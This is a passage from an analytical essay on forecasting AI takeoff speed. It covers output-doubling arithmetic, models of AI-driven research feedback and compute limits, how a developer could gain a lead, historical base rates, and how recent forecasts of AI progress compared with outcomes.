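A slow takeoff with a one-year doubling in 2029 would require world output to double between the start of 2025 and the start of 2029. If output grew by about 3% in each of 2025 and 2026, it would then have to grow by about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028. People who expect AI to double output in a single year before 2030 are therefore almost committed to expecting a fast takeoff.

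Output may also be a poor measure of how powerful AI is. Suppose people spend half their money on each of two kinds of goods and always buy them in fixed proportions. If AI makes one kind ten times cheaper, people can buy 82% more of both. An AI that makes that kind 10,000 times cheaper would let them buy just under 100% more, even though it could be far more dangerous than the first.

### Rapid progress from small steps

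In a discussion published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first, but objected that it may come only just before the better one. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows if it leads to more than one, so a tiny change near that threshold makes a huge difference.

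AI research may have a similar threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when AI's help with AI research could keep accelerating progress even if the number of researchers and the amount of computation stayed fixed. In his model, two things have to improve fast enough:

- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If it improves too slowly, the tasks that only people can do hold back all the others.
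- **Efficiency** is how much research AI does per unit of computation on those tasks. If it improves too slowly, developers have to spread the same computation over more tasks, and the supply of automated research hardly grows.

Each condition requires a ratio to exceed 1. The ratio for efficiency is

r = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

Tadepalli estimates this as 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with both growth rates measured in logarithms. Each doubling of cumulative research effort then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain the next round. For capability, he combines METR's time horizons with a Pareto tail for the lengths of research tasks. With an exponent of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He estimates the capability ratio at 3.45, well above 1.

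Tadepalli varied these inputs in 200,000 simulations, and in 49% of them both ratios exceeded 1. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and mostly describe earlier AI development.

The model contains no great inventions. Technology improves continuously, yet if both ratios are above 1 it becomes infinite in a finite time, which in reality means that it speeds up until something outside the model stops it. The smaller ratio, r, determines how quickly this happens. Doubling cumulative research takes twice as much work as the doubling before, but AI now works 2^r times as fast. In the long run, therefore,

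time for one doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1−r)

With r at 1.07, each doubling takes about 95% as long as the last. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would take about 21 years in total. With r at 2.21, the top of Tadepalli's 95% range, they would take less than two years. The 49% therefore includes both explosions that would be overwhelming within two years and explosions that would look like slightly accelerating progress for a decade.

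The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. One of the four estimates Tadepalli combines, from Gundlach and colleagues, counts only gains that do not depend on larger budgets. It is 0.09 a year, which by itself would give a ratio of about 0.1. This may be far too low, because it measures the efficiency of training, while the model requires as an input the efficiency of running AI. But if computation were fixed, gains like the Transformer's would stop growing, so we shouldn't dismiss the estimate.

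Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the limit that computation could set with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 doesn't increase capability until T rises as well, and when both reach 1,000, capability is a million. AI could then invent excellent algorithms without becoming more capable until more chips were available. Experiments need computation too, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024. Tadepalli makes an explosion look easier by leaving out both training and experiments, but harder by leaving out the possibility that AI becomes better than any person at choosing what to research.

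In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues thought the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself. They roughly calculated that it would do so only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive over a 16-point rise, which is only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is too high, but also that the effect of each point is growing.

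They also expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. If two steps cost the same and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost only halves, and further progress on that step saves very little. Many small improvements could therefore produce a burst that soon ends.

The apparent length of takeoff also depends on where one starts counting. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives the researcher Tom Davidson's estimate of about a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them in less than three years. For the same change within AI research, his estimate is only about 30%. He expects AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so by the time it can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, the feedback from AI speeding up AI research would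 already be well under way.

### Trends, warning, leads and output

The three views of progress have different consequences for forecasters.

| | A few great inventions | Many small improvements | Steady growth with rare changes of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far trends extend | Until the current invention runs out or another arrives | As long as effort and computation keep growing | Until the pace changes |
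| Warning | Short, unless the invention starts out crude | Years of increasingly useful systems | Little before the change |
| One developer's lead | Potentially decisive | Small | Larger as the pace rises |
| Response of output | Decades, if firms must reorganise | Gradual | Within about 20 years |

A change in the pace of AI progress is hard to notice in time. METR compared Anthropic's progress before and after October 2025 and published its estimate 13 months later. If progress really was 1.9 times as fast after the change, Anthropic had by then made about two years' worth of progress at the old pace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, therefore recommends monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. It identifies the automation of AI research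 as the most relevant early sign.

A great invention can give more warning than a change in the pace of progress. Aeroplanes, for example, flew short distances years before they could cross the Atlantic. A secret method that worked well from the start would give much less warning.

To illustrate Hanson's argument about leads, suppose two developers start with the same algorithms, but one also has ten secret improvements worth 5% each. Its algorithms are then about 1.6 times as good as the other's. A single secret invention worth as much as a hundred such improvements would make them 130 times as good.

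But small steps can still add up to a large lead. If a rival always stays six months behind, the leader's algorithms are 1.6 times as good as the rival's when algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, and ten times as good when they improve 100-fold a year. Feedback could therefore give one developer a decisive lead even if Hanson is right that innovations are mostly small. To rule this out, he would also have to assume that rivals can copy or buy the leader's improvements quickly. Two companies' models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within a short time of each other, which gives him some support.

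The 20-year estimate for output comes from Hanson's observation that each past change of growth mode took less than one doubling time of the old mode. World output now doubles in 15 to 20 years, so 20 years is only an upper limit. For most people's planning, a change that takes two years is very different from one that takes 20.

### Which history to use

Past technologies can provide a base rate only if AI resembles them. One option is to treat AI as a single technology. AI Impacts found robust jumps, each worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, in 32% of its trends, but a forecaster needs the chance of a jump around the time AI reaches roughly human level. If each trend covered a century and jumps fell at random, the chance of one in any given five years would be about 2%. But the timing may not be random. The aeroplane caused its jump by crossing a threshold, and human-level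 AI could cause one the same way if companies no longer need a person to check and finish its work.

Another option is to treat AI as one more general purpose technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that AI appears to have all the usual characteristics of one. If it follows steam or electricity, its main effect on productivity could be decades away. However, *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that AI investment will average about 3.6% of American GDP a year in 2025–2032, a larger share than in the canal, railway or electrification booms.

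AI's effect on output so far is small. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom. The first figure is low because most of the investment is spent on imports. Both figures measure extra demand, and Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in American productivity has causes older than generative AI.

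These figures fit the slow start of earlier general purpose technologies, but they can't rule out explosive growth. In the example where AI output triples every year, total output grows by only 4% in one year and doubles in the year five years later.

The third option is a change of growth mode. The past changes Hanson identifies made growth 60 to 250 times faster. Another of that size would cut a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Three cases in about two million years give almost no basis for estimating how likely a fourth is this decade. The smaller breaks Philippon identifies are more frequent, and his annual probability of 0.5–1% implies a 5–10% chance of one in the next ten years.

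The case for calling AI a new growth mode is stronger than it was for steam or electricity, because AI can do research. In Kremer's account, growth sped up because more people produced more ideas, which in turn supported more people. That loop broke when rising incomes stopped leading families to have more children, but extra output can still pay for more AI systems that do research. Whether this restores the acceleration depends on the ratios that Tadepalli tried to estimate, so better measurements of them would improve forecasts more than another historical base rate would.

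### How recent forecasts have done

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on geopolitical questions, and the general public did worst. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

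Todd attributes many of his errors to a change of pace. Capabilities had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether this would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. A shared assumption about pace can make many forecasts wrong in the same direction, so dozens of misses may reflect only one or two independent mistakes.

Forecasters did not always underestimate AI progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly right, although forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. Most of the people whose forecasts Todd reviewed also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. AI's capabilities advanced quickly over this period without large economic effects, which fits the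 weak-links argument.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recently made a much larger revision. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. Twelve weeks later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The main new evidence was METR's study of Anthropic, from which the group calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

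One of their new methods keeps only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and half of those reach the automated researcher by February 2027. That date is uncertain, partly because a model that gave less than a 4% chance to what happened may be wrong in other ways. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and if it is high partly because of noise, selecting the few simulations that match it will make progress look too fast.

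Their simplest method avoids most of the first problem. It extends the recent rate of improvement with no further acceleration, and still gives a date in the second half of 2027. That forecast depends only on the new pace being real and lasting another year, not on a great invention or an explosion.
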